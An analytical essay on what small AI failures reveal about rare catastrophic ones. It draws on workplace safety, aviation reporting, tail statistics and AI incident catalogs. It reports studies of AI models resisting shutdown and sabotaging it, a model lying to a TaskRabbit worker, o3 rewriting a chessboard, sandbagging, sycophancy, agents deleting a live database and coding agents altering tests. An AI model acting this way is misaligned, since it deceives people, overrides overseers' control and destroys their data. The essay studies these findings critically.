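In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, published a ratio based on an insurance company's records: for every serious injury, there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. The American Society of Safety Professionals notes that some safety managers still build whole programs around this ratio, known as Heinrich's triangle, while others reject the concept. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) separates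 two claims that grew out of it: that the numbers form a triangle, and that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. The second claim matters more because, if the causes differ, a company can eliminate thousands of small accidents without preventing any deaths.

Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check his ratio, and other data give quite different ratios. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of safety incidents did no harm and 18 percent did minor harm. That is between four and five harmless events for each minor injury, compared with about ten in Heinrich's ratio. American mines recorded nearly seven non-permanent injuries for every harmless event from 2000 to 2012, so the triangle's base was narrower than its middle. Mines must report only certain harmless events, such as roof falls and fires that burn for more than half an hour, so the ratio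 depends partly on the reporting rules.

The claim about causes also has critics. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former global safety director at General Motors recalls noticing in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers were unrelated to those that caused sprains and strains. Senior managers were hard to persuade because they believed that nearly eliminating minor injuries would also eliminate deaths.

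Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on 27,446 mines by checking whether the number of lesser events at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year.

| Each additional event of this kind | Number on record | Odds of a death the next year | The same, allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | × 6.63 | × 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 99,643 | × 1.10 | No clear effect |
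| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | × 1.19 | No clear effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 22,140 | × 1.08 | × 1.02 |

Much of the raw relationship comes from exposure. Mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind, and doubling the hours multiplied the odds of a death by about 1.7. After adjusting for hours, Yorio and Moore found that additional ordinary injuries predicted almost nothing about deaths, but harmless events still had a small effect. They suggest this is because about three quarters of the harmless events were falls of roof or rock face, which could easily have killed someone. That explanation is sensible, but it is a guess because they did not study causes.

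The result also depends on how researchers sort the injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injury in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none, even after adjusting for hours worked. Yorio and Moore conclude that reducing minor events should reduce deaths, but by an unknown proportion.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out, while a gauge wrongly showed the level falling. The tower overflowed, relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. Everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close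 as 121 feet to the base of the stack.

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board reported in 2007 that a very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger at its Texas City refinery. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting executive that the injury rate was the best ever. BP's executives considered intervening further but held back because injury rates had improved. Most workplace injuries come from simple accidents such as falls, and a refinery can become very good at preventing those while its gauges and valves decay.

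Other small failures did point toward the explosion. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The same venting system had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and BP investigated only two of them as safety incidents. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years. CSB describes the departures from normal operation in March 2005 as more serious in degree than earlier ones "but similar in kind".

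CSB already knew about the explosion when it looked for warnings. Refineries where similar leaks didn't lead to a disaster don't get an investigation of this size, so we can't use the case to estimate how often eight releases lead to one. The case is better evidence about which minor failures to count, because the site had both injuries and leaks, but only the leaks came from the process that eventually killed people.

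### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on their approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

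The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report in their own words anything that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they remove anything that would identify the person. The FAA will not fine or suspend people who accidentally break a rule if they report it within ten days, had no violation in the previous five years, and were not involved in a crime or an accident.

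Many of the repairs are small. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a chart that did not match the one controllers were using. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) also credits the system with considerable input into the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential activity during critical phases of flight, and with a part in the origins of collision avoidance systems. This is NASA's account of its own program, and NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

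ASRS analysts find hazards by reading reports, not by counting them. A single good report about the mountain near Dulles might have been enough to identify the hazard there. ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and now generally receives more than 10,000. If near misses and deaths came in a fixed ratio, deaths should also have risen about 25-fold. Flying instead became far safer, so the rise in reports must largely reflect more traffic and a greater willingness to report.

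Other institutions have to establish the causes. According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online*, the program does not verify reports but passes information to authorities who can investigate. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) attributes much of transport safety's success to investigative boards that use flight recorders and other evidence to find root causes, and recommends a similar board for AI.

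Fixing a problem in aviation also helps many people, because crews from different airlines fly the same approaches with the same charts and types of aircraft. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, observed that AI failures tended to be specific to one system and setting, whereas problems in older fields usually came from faulty parts that many systems shared. This is less true now that many AI products run on the same few models. But developers keep changing those models, while physical hazards in aviation, such as the mountain near Dulles, stay the same.

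Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would take part as readily as airlines did. A railroad version of ASRS, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the technical details that others would need in order to learn from a failure.

### The size of the hundredth loss

Even if small and large failures share a cause, the small ones may reveal little about how bad a large one could be. That severity depends on the tail of the distribution, which is how quickly losses become rarer as they get bigger. If the tail is heavy, enormous losses are still rare, but much more common than ordinary losses would suggest.

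Suppose 99 failures of an AI product have each cost somebody money, and compare two rules for how likely a loss is to exceed x dollars. Half of all losses exceed $2,000 under both rules.

| | Thin tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a loss exceeds x | e^(−x / 2,885) | 1,000 / x |
| Typical largest loss among the first 99 | $14,000 | $143,000 |
| Chance that the hundredth loss sets a new record | 1% | 1% |
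| If it does, chance that it is at least double the old record | 2% | 50% |
| If it does, chance that it is at least ten times the old record | Practically zero | 10% |

The largest loss so far is a reasonable guide to the worst that is likely to happen next if the distribution of losses has a thin tail, but not if it has a heavy one.

A record of 99 failures may not reveal a heavy tail. If 99 percent of failures cost $10,000 and 1 percent cost $1 billion, there is a 37 percent chance (0.99^99) that the first 99 will all cost $10,000. Anyone who averaged them would expect the hundredth to cost $10,000, when the true average is about $10 million.

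Losses this uneven do occur in software. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) examined thefts and other losses from blockchain-based financial systems and found that fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80 percent of the money lost. The paper also reports that the losses follow a power law, the family of curves that includes the heavy-tailed rule above. This claim is less convincing because the paper cites a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation, and in the usual form of the test, a value that low is evidence against the fitted curve.

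Trout and colleagues found that AI incidents per unit of use seem to be falling, but they think the largest loss from a single incident is rising. They warn that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. Insurers normally reduce their risk by selling many policies, but if one loss can exceed all the others combined, each new policy may add more risk of ruin than its premium covers.

### Extrapolating to extremes

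Statisticians have methods for estimating events larger than any on record, such as a flood that comes once in a thousand years. They fit a curve to the largest observations and extend it. For a heavy tail, the chance that a loss already above some high threshold u also exceeds x is roughly

(u / x)^(1/ξ),

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how heavy the tail is. In the example above, ξ is 1. Turning the formula around, the loss that only a share p of these large losses exceed is u × p^(−ξ).

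Because ξ is in the exponent, a small error in it has an enormous effect. Suppose an analyst has 100 losses and estimates from the ten above $10,000 that ξ is 1. With only ten observations, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. The loss that only one failure in a million exceeds would then be between $1 million and $1 trillion.

More data would narrow the range, but only if the events are comparable, their sizes are on a numerical scale, and the process that produces them stays the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies extreme value methods to a case that comes closer to these conditions. It estimates the probability that each of many test queries will make a model misbehave, and uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk when people send the model far more queries. The events are comparable because they are all queries to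 a model about one type of behavior. The forecast still assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send, and it doesn't estimate how much damage a bad response would cause.

AI incident catalogs do not meet the conditions. They combine many types of failure from systems that keep changing, and larger harms are more likely to be recorded. They also rarely quantify the harm. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) studies how concentrated severity is in 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker, but it treats the severity scores as ordinal, so a higher score means worse harm by an unknown amount. The scale also stops at "Catastrophic", so an event a thousand times worse than the worst on record could get the same score.

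*RiskNet* (2026) finds a heavy tail in the number of news reports per incident, using a data set of 54,386 AI incidents. Most incidents get little coverage and a few get a great deal. But coverage is a poor measure of harm, since a fake photograph of a celebrity can attract more reporters than a large fraud.

Cybersecurity has much more data, but loss figures are still often missing. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (2023) covered 84,373 incidents but had the financial loss for only 3,978, under 5 percent. The losses also differed enough among four types of incident that each type needed its own model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) used public records of cyber and software losses to check that its scale of possible losses from AI agents was plausible, but deliberately left out any estimate of how often agents would cause such losses.

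### The same path to both

We can learn about large failures from small ones only where the same causal path leads to both. Suppose a path produces n small failures a year, and each has a chance s of turning into a disaster. The expected number of disasters a year is then n × s. If s stays the same, halving the number of small failures halves the expected number of disasters. A sprained ankle has zero chance of turning into a refinery explosion, so counting sprained ankles doesn't help predict explosions.

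The chance s can also change while n stays the same. When BP put trailers near the vent stack, each release became more likely to kill someone, though releases were no more frequent.

Accidental deletion by AI agents meets the condition fairly well. An agent with permission to change files misjudges what a command will remove, and nothing stops it from going ahead. It might delete a professor's lecture notes or, as in the Replit case, a company's live database. The same mistake can lead to either loss, and the damage depends on what the agent has access to and whether anyone kept a backup. A report of lost lecture notes is therefore a reason to check agents that handle hospital records, provided that an agent's mistake caused the loss and not, say, a fault in the file storage. As companies give agents access to more important systems, losses will rise even if the agents make no more mistakes.

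Invented legal citations are not a useful warning of one of the disasters people fear most, in which AI helps somebody build a biological weapon, because the two come about differently. A false citation causes trouble when a chatbot makes up a plausible court case and a lawyer fails to check it. The weapon would require accurate information and a person determined to use it. A model that invents less might be more useful to that person, so the number of false citations could fall while the danger grew. False citations may still warn of other serious harms that come about in much the same way, such as a chatbot inventing a drug dose.

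Yampolskiy fears a single unrecoverable failure. Small failures would be a warning of it only if it developed through steps that less capable systems also take.

### Weak safety practice as a common cause

This view of causes is arguably too narrow. Two accidents may have nothing in common technically and still both happen because a company neglects safety. At Texas City, the CSB itself traced failures well beyond the unit that exploded to the way BP ran the refinery. BP had sought budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again in 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. Workers feared the consequences of reporting problems. Within months of the explosion, the refinery had two more serious accidents, one of which caused a reported $30 million in damage.

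On this view, a run of minor failures at an AI company is a warning even if none of them could grow into a disaster. A developer that ignores bug reports and rushes its testing may release a chatbot that invents citations and also leave a dangerous model poorly secured. I think this is right about companies, but a simple count of failures is still an unreliable warning. Texas City had weak safety practice but a low injury rate, because BP measured and rewarded reducing injuries. An AI company could likewise train its chatbot to avoid embarrassing replies without improving anything else. A careful company may also report more failures than a careless one, because it looks for them.

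The CSB also recommends tracking whether safety work gets done, such as whether inspections happen on time. At Texas City, the completion rate for process safety tasks fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, after BP stopped using it to calculate bonuses. A comparable figure for an AI developer would be the share of known serious faults it fixes before releasing its next model. Outsiders could learn more from that figure than from the number of incidents, but they can't get it from news-based catalogs, because companies seldom announce which faults they haven't fixed.

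## When does a failure in a narrow system tell us about a general agent?

Many catalog entries are about narrow systems, such as image classifiers and game programs, but writers also cite them as evidence about general agents. Whether an entry is good evidence depends on which of three claims the writer is making.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | OpenAI's circling boat |
|---|---|---|
| This can happen | One verified case | Established. A system that learns from a game's score can outscore people without finishing the race |
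| This happens often | A rate | Unknown. OpenAI gave no count of agents that raced properly |
| This will happen in a different kind of system | A mechanism that the other system shares | Depends on whether the other system also learns from an incomplete reward |

One failure is enough to refute a claim that such failures can't happen. If a developer promises that its agent never deletes files without permission, one unauthorized deletion proves the developer wrong. The case must be real, which rules out the tank classifier and the rogue drone. But we can't tell from one deletion how common such deletions are, or whether agents of another design are prone to them. In his superset argument, Yampolskiy claims that AGI inherits every failure of every narrow system. He infers directly from the fact that a failure can happen in one kind of system that it will happen in another.

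### Why a list of examples is weak evidence of frequency

Suppose researchers search a million runs of a system for a particular failure and publish an example. We want to know whether the failure occurs once in 100 runs or once in 100,000. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over the other. It is the probability of the observation if the failure is common, divided by its probability if the failure is rare. We multiply our earlier odds that the failure is common by this ratio to update them.

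If the failure is rare, a million runs will contain about ten cases, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 0.99995. If it is common, the chance is even closer to 1, so the ratio of the two chances is about 1.00005. Someone who first thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, after learning that at least one case occurred, put the probability that the failure is common at 50.001 percent.

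| Observation | Probability if 1 run in 100 fails | Probability if 1 run in 100,000 fails | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in a million runs | Practically 1 | 0.99995 | 1.00005 |
| At least ten failures in a million runs | Practically 1 | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| At least one failure in 100 runs picked at random | 0.63 | 0.001 | About 630 |

We can learn far more from a hundred runs picked at random than from one published example out of a million runs, because a failure among the hundred would be unlikely if failures were rare.

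A longer list of failures helps only if we know how many training runs people watched to compile it. Sixty failures in a million runs would practically rule out a rate of one in 100,000, but sixty in a hundred million would be fewer than that rate predicts. Krakovna's list had about 60 examples by 2020, and nobody knows how many runs people had watched by then.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, told The New York Times in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) that with billions of people using Google's services, even a glitch that affects one user in a billion will surface. Google has good reason to worry about rare glitches, since a single one can do a lot of harm. But a glitch in such a widely used product doesn't by itself show that the product is unreliable.

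The same trick can make a group of people look bad. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of news stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. The blogger then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random, after one of them yelled at him, and that he knows of no evidence that they behave worse than anyone else. Even if every story is true, the list is no evidence of a problem with cardiologists, because there are a great many of them and the list leaves out the ones who did nothing wrong.

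### Bacteria and animals

Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to the system measured. In 2022 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued both sides of the question of how far one can extrapolate from existing systems to future ones.

Growth in size can produce behavior that smaller systems don't show at all. Steinhardt borrowed this idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". One of his examples is few-shot learning, in which a language model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but it appeared as they grew. Another example is "grokking", which came with longer training. After 1,000 steps, small networks trained on artificial mathematical problems got every training problem right and almost every new problem wrong. Their performance on new problems suddenly began to climb after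 about 100,000 steps, and it was nearly perfect by a million.

If abilities can appear this way, so can failures. A catalog of today's failures can't include one that requires an ability no system has yet.

Steinhardt dated four such shifts to roughly 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and inferred from the shrinking gaps that trends would break more and more often. He conceded that his list probably suffered from selection bias and favored recent events. Yampolskiy's timeline had the same problem, and Steinhardt had only four data points to Yampolskiy's sixteen. But Steinhardt also looked for similar shifts in other sciences and found they were common, especially in biology.

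But Steinhardt also argued that some findings survive these shifts. Researchers discovered in 2013 that they could fool image classifiers with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. By 2022, training methods had changed and networks had acquired few-shot learning, but as far as he knew, every neural network was still vulnerable to such attacks. The main partial remedy, training on inputs altered this way, was also the same everywhere.

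His best analogy comes from molecular biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a loose circle of scientists called the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria because these were the simplest systems available. Some colleagues doubted that such simple systems could teach them much about complex organisms. The group's work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, the basis of genetic engineering, and Jacques Monod later studied a gut bacterium to work out how genes switch on and off. The details differ in humans, who have about 30 trillion cells to a bacterium's one, but most of the essentials carried over.

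One reply is that all life shares an ancestry, while two AI systems may have little in common. Steinhardt had some sympathy with this but thought it made the phage group's bet look safer than it was. He argued that a finding generalizes because of some mechanism, which people often recognize only afterwards.

One of his readers raised a harder objection, that the phage group already knew a good deal about humans and so knew what to look for in bacteria. An alien scientist with a completely different biology, who had only bacteria to study, might conclude that the intelligent creatures on Earth reproduce by splitting in two and find their way around mainly by sensing chemicals. The reader thought that AI researchers are in the alien's position, since nobody has yet seen the systems they most want to understand.

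The objection is a good one, but the alien would be partly right, because human cells do divide in two. Its mistake would be to apply a fact about cells to whole people, and it would be less likely to do so if it understood why bacteria divide. Similarly, "game programs drive boats in circles" and "systems exploit rewards that leave out part of the goal" describe the same event, but the first is a poor prediction about a general agent and the second is a much better one.

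Steinhardt also thought machine learning had an advantage over fields like economics, where findings often fail to carry over to new settings, because machine learning researchers can run controlled experiments quickly and cheaply. That advantage mostly disappears when the evidence is a catalog entry, because an incident happens once, under conditions nobody chose, and the system may have changed by the time anyone tries to reproduce the failure.

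### Toy examples and real incidents

A year later, Rose Hadshar worked with the research group AI Impacts on *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which collects the evidence for three behaviors that people fear in advanced AI: specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, and power-seeking. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. Power-seeking means active efforts to gain and keep power in ways the designers did not intend. Hadshar rated the evidence quite differently for each behavior.

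| Behavior | Evidence from actual systems | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Strong, with over 70 listed examples, a few of them from products in use | No example was catastrophic |
| Goal misgeneralization | Weak, with few examples | All came from demonstrations, and none did any harm |
| Power-seeking | Weak, though the theoretical arguments are strong | No convincing case outside toy environments |

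Hadshar's example of misgeneralization shows why the evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. It may have learned the goal "reach the corner", or it may have had no goal and followed a habit of moving up and right. Hadshar points out that the researchers could observe only what the agent did. The training mazes also differed very crudely from the test mazes, so the result does not show that the same would happen in realistic conditions.

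Wrong goals can also be hard to tell from incompetence. One medical system learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign that a skin tumor was malignant. A hospital that tested it on photographs without rulers would find it diagnosed cancer badly and would probably not use it. A system with the wrong goal is dangerous when it still performs well enough for people to trust it.

For power-seeking, by contrast, the theory was stronger than the observations. The theoretical argument is that resources and freedom of action help with almost any goal, so a capable agent has a reason to acquire them whatever its final goal. Hadshar also cites mathematical proofs for certain classes of agent. By 2023, however, the observations were mostly of toy agents and of language models whose answers to researchers' questions expressed a wish for power. Hadshar notes that a model might write such things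 only because its training text contains them.

Hadshar concluded that the evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking was "concerning but inconclusive". She interviewed six researchers, none of them skeptics, and found that examples played a surprisingly small part in their reasoning. One of them, Krakovna, gave theoretical arguments about 60 percent of the weight and examples about 40 percent, but said she was more or less making the numbers up.

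While gathering material, Hadshar found that almost all of the examples on lists of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization came from demonstrations and toy environments. The incident databases had plenty of real-world failures, but their descriptions did not connect these failures to claims about risk. The MIT labels now attached to incidents do not fully solve this problem. For example, the AI Incident Database lists the boat race as a "post-deployment" failure, though the boat was only used in OpenAI's experiments.

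The best evidence would be a failure that has a known cause and happened in ordinary use. Hadshar found a few. In one, a health care system was supposed to identify the sickest patients, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of care. Less money is spent on Black patients because they have less access to care, so the system rated them as healthier than white patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. Its developers had substituted something easy to measure for what they wanted, as OpenAI did with the boat.

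### What the ape-language studies got wrong

Experiments on general agents can mislead even though researchers can test the very models that people worry about and needn't generalize from another kind of system. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticize research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

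Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed at first to succeed. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded such combinations without asking how often an ape would produce an apt one by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim with the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs that repeatedly demanded an orange, in no particular order. Terrace had hoped to prove that Nim could use language, and his results led funders to abandon the field.

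Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in work on scheming, including reliance on anecdote. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model lied to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get him to solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell this story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

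Some studies also lack control conditions. In an early study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did, as any model that follows instructions would be expected to. In a study of chess, researchers reported that models often hacked the game when playing against a powerful chess program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this was true of OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74 percent of games, but the figure for DeepSeek R1 was only 8 percent. Unexpected moves also counted as hacks, though they might just have been bad moves.

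They also object to stories that make an ordinary result sound sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish its task at all costs and also to shut itself down, it has to disobey one of the instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert after reading that another was better would face a similar conflict, but nobody would treat its choice as evidence that it threatens humanity. Finally, they think that words such as "pretending" and "willing" attribute beliefs and desires to models without enough evidence, since a model may only be playing a role, much as an actor can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to commit crimes.

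A researcher who had worked on several of the criticized papers accepted much of this but argued that the need for a control depends on the purpose of the experiment. A control is essential for measuring how inclined a model is to misbehave, because anyone can get a model to misbehave by telling it to. One clear demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something sophisticated, and in red-teaming, a single violation of the developer's rules is enough. This defense holds only when people cite the experiments to show that a model can do something, not that it often does.

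The same researcher flatly rejected the complaint about language, arguing that if a model plays a character, the character's beliefs and desires matter because users deal with the character. That seems right for describing behavior within one setting. It doesn't settle whether the character will stay the same in another setting, which we need to know to make a forecast.

A dispute about whether models resist shutdown shows how much control experiments can add. The research group Palisade reported that models sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut them down mid-task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt explained that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026)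 then ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models with many versions of the instructions. Clearer wording changed the results, but some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

The two findings are compatible, since models differ and so did the instructions. A member of Palisade's team has said that both sides attribute the behavior largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than a general wish to survive. This matters for prediction because a model with a drive to finish should be most likely to resist while it still has work to do, whereas one that wanted to survive would have a reason to resist at any time. The original anecdote is consistent with both explanations.

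Newer work tries to address other parts of the criticism. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies the features of a scenario independently. It also runs separate tests of whether an agent schemes on its own and whether it can scheme with guidance. Its agents still work in an artificial world, where another language model makes up the results of every tool they use.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected more than 183,000 transcripts of conversations with AI systems that people had posted on X, and identified 698 incidents of scheming or related behavior between October 2025 and March 2026. These incidents rebut the complaint that such behavior occurs only in contrived experiments. They are weaker evidence of how often it occurs, because people post the conversations that alarm them. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose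 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. But Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of the tasks people were giving agents, and greater use could account for much of the rest.

### A five-part test

Before we use one system's failure to predict failures in a different kind of system, we have to decide whether it came from something specific to that product or something both systems share. The most useful observations are the ones that would surprise us if the cause were specific to the product. Five questions help us find them.

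1. **Mechanism.** Can we state the cause without mentioning the domain? "It crashed boats" fails, and "its reward omitted part of the goal" passes.
2. **Architecture.** Has the failure occurred in systems with different designs? A quirk of one program should not turn up in an unrelated one.
3. **Trend.** Has anyone measured whether it gets better or worse as systems become more capable? General agents will be more capable than the systems in most catalogs.
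4. **Fixes.** Did it persist after people tried to fix it? A fault that one patch removes for good probably won't be around in later systems.
5. **Control.** Has anyone compared the failure with a case in which the supposed cause was absent? Without this, the mechanism is a guess.

A failure doesn't need to pass all five to be informative. The question about mechanism matters most, because without knowing the mechanism we can't tell which other systems are relevant.

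### Black people tagged as gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labeled pictures of him and a friend, both of whom are Black, as "gorillas". Two former Google employees told The New York Times that the company had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. More generally, a system that learns from examples makes more mistakes on cases that are rare among them. The explanation for the Google Photos failure, though, rests on the two employees' account and not on a published experiment.

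Similar mistakes have occurred in other products. Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing. According to PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), Apple's photo app mistook a writer's late grandmother, who was born in Ghana, for a dog. Researchers have also tested CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, and later models of the same type. They gave each model a set of labels, some offensive, and recorded which it chose for photographs of faces.

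| Study | Faces labeled as animals | Faces labeled as criminals |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) | 4.9% overall; about 14% of Black faces and under 8% for every other group | 16.5% of men, 9.8% of women, including labels such as "thief" |
| *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) | | Black men: 14% with 400 million training images, 77.4% with about 2 billion |
| *DataComp* (2023) | Very unlikely, with a top score of 0.1% in any group | A "significant proportion" |

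*Evaluating CLIP* compares error rates between groups, which provides a control that the original incident lacked. If the model were merely bad at recognizing people, it should have made the mistake about equally often for everyone. The rates differed between groups, but they also depend on which labels are available. When the label "child" was added, the model classified far fewer people under 20 as animals or criminals.

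Later models almost never labeled people as animals, but labeling Black men as criminals became far more common with a larger set of training images, even though the model got slightly better at recognizing ordinary objects. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) also cites evidence that larger models can amplify racial bias when their data are unbalanced. The studies used different photographs and training data, and some of the *DataComp* models had learned from pictures with blurred faces, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. Still, someone who tracked only the gorilla label would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

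Google's fix means we can't use the original app to tell whether the failure persisted. The company stopped the app from labeling anything as a gorilla. When The New York Times tested it with 44 images eight years later, the app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Google said the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm. A catalog would contain no new cases from the app in those years, whether or not the underlying system had improved.

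The photo app's failure passes the tests well enough to support the prediction that general agents trained on examples will probably do worse on people and situations that are rare in their training data, unless developers correct for it. An agent that screens job applicants or reads medical images could easily have this problem. But the incident is not evidence that an agent will pursue its own goal, because the app was not pursuing anything when it applied the wrong label.

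### The boat race

The mechanism behind the boat race failure is more likely to carry over to a general agent. OpenAI drew the general lesson in 2016 that designers often can't capture exactly what they want, so they reward something imperfect that they can measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* formalizes this problem. It calls a true reward and its stand-in "unhackable" if no change in behavior can raise the stand-in while lowering the true reward.

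In a simplified version of the race, finishing earns 100 points, circling earns 120 and sitting still earns nothing, while the designers care only about finishing. If the boat can only finish or sit still, a higher score always means a better result, so the score is unhackable. Once the boat can also circle, it can gain 20 points by abandoning the race.

The paper proves that if an agent can adopt any strategy, including random mixtures, two rewards that don't rank all strategies identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and so treats all behavior alike. With a finite list of strategies, useful unhackable pairs always exist. The theorem shows that gaming is nearly always possible in principle, but not that a given system will discover how. It also suggests why capability might matter, since a more capable agent has more strategies within reach.

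The failure also occurs in very different systems, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one boat game. The same paper mentions an electronic circuit, designed by simulated evolution, that was supposed to generate a regular signal and instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The health care system that predicted costs was not an agent, and o3, which tried to rewrite the chessboard in most of its games, is a language model.

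On the trend, Hadshar cites a study in which more capable agents with faulty rewards strayed further from the intended goal, sometimes quite suddenly.

Whether the failure persists after attempts to fix it depends on whether we mean this boat's behavior or the general type of failure. A reward for progress around the course would probably have stopped the boat from circling. OpenAI suggested more general remedies, including imitating human players and learning from human feedback, and thought that a very small amount of feedback might have been enough. Developers later used human feedback to train language models on a large scale. But human approval is also an imperfect measure of what people want, and Hadshar reports early experiments in which models with more of this training were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. She is cautious about the cause, since the models may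 also have been imitating flattery in their training text.

The evidence from the boat race is weakest on the control experiment. OpenAI compared the agent's score with those of human players, which established that circling scored higher than racing. It did not report training the same agent on the same game with a better reward. That experiment would have been fairly easy to run, and if the agent had kept circling, the result would have cast doubt on the idea that the original reward caused the circling.

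Even without it, the case for expecting this failure in general agents is much stronger than the case from the photo app, and specific enough to act on. A company that rewards a coding agent for passing tests should check whether the agent has altered the tests, although the boat race doesn't show how often to expect that.

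## Which failures have persisted or grown as systems became more capable?

OpenAI's circling boat dates from 2016, and ten years of better training could have made such failures rare. We can check by measuring the same type of failure in weaker and stronger systems. Researchers have done this for specification gaming, goal misgeneralization, weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), though more thoroughly for some than for others.

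### Why a stronger optimizer can do worse

A designer who wants outcomes with a high true value V usually has to reward a score S that measures it imperfectly:

S = V + E,

where E is the error. A system that searches for the highest score will favor options with a high V, but it will also favor options with a high E, since both raise the score. The more options it can search, the more error it picks up.

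In the table's invented example, V and E vary independently, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last column, one option in 10,000 is a loophole with a score of 10 and a true value of −5.

| Options searched | Best score, on average | True value of that option | True value if there are loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | −5 |

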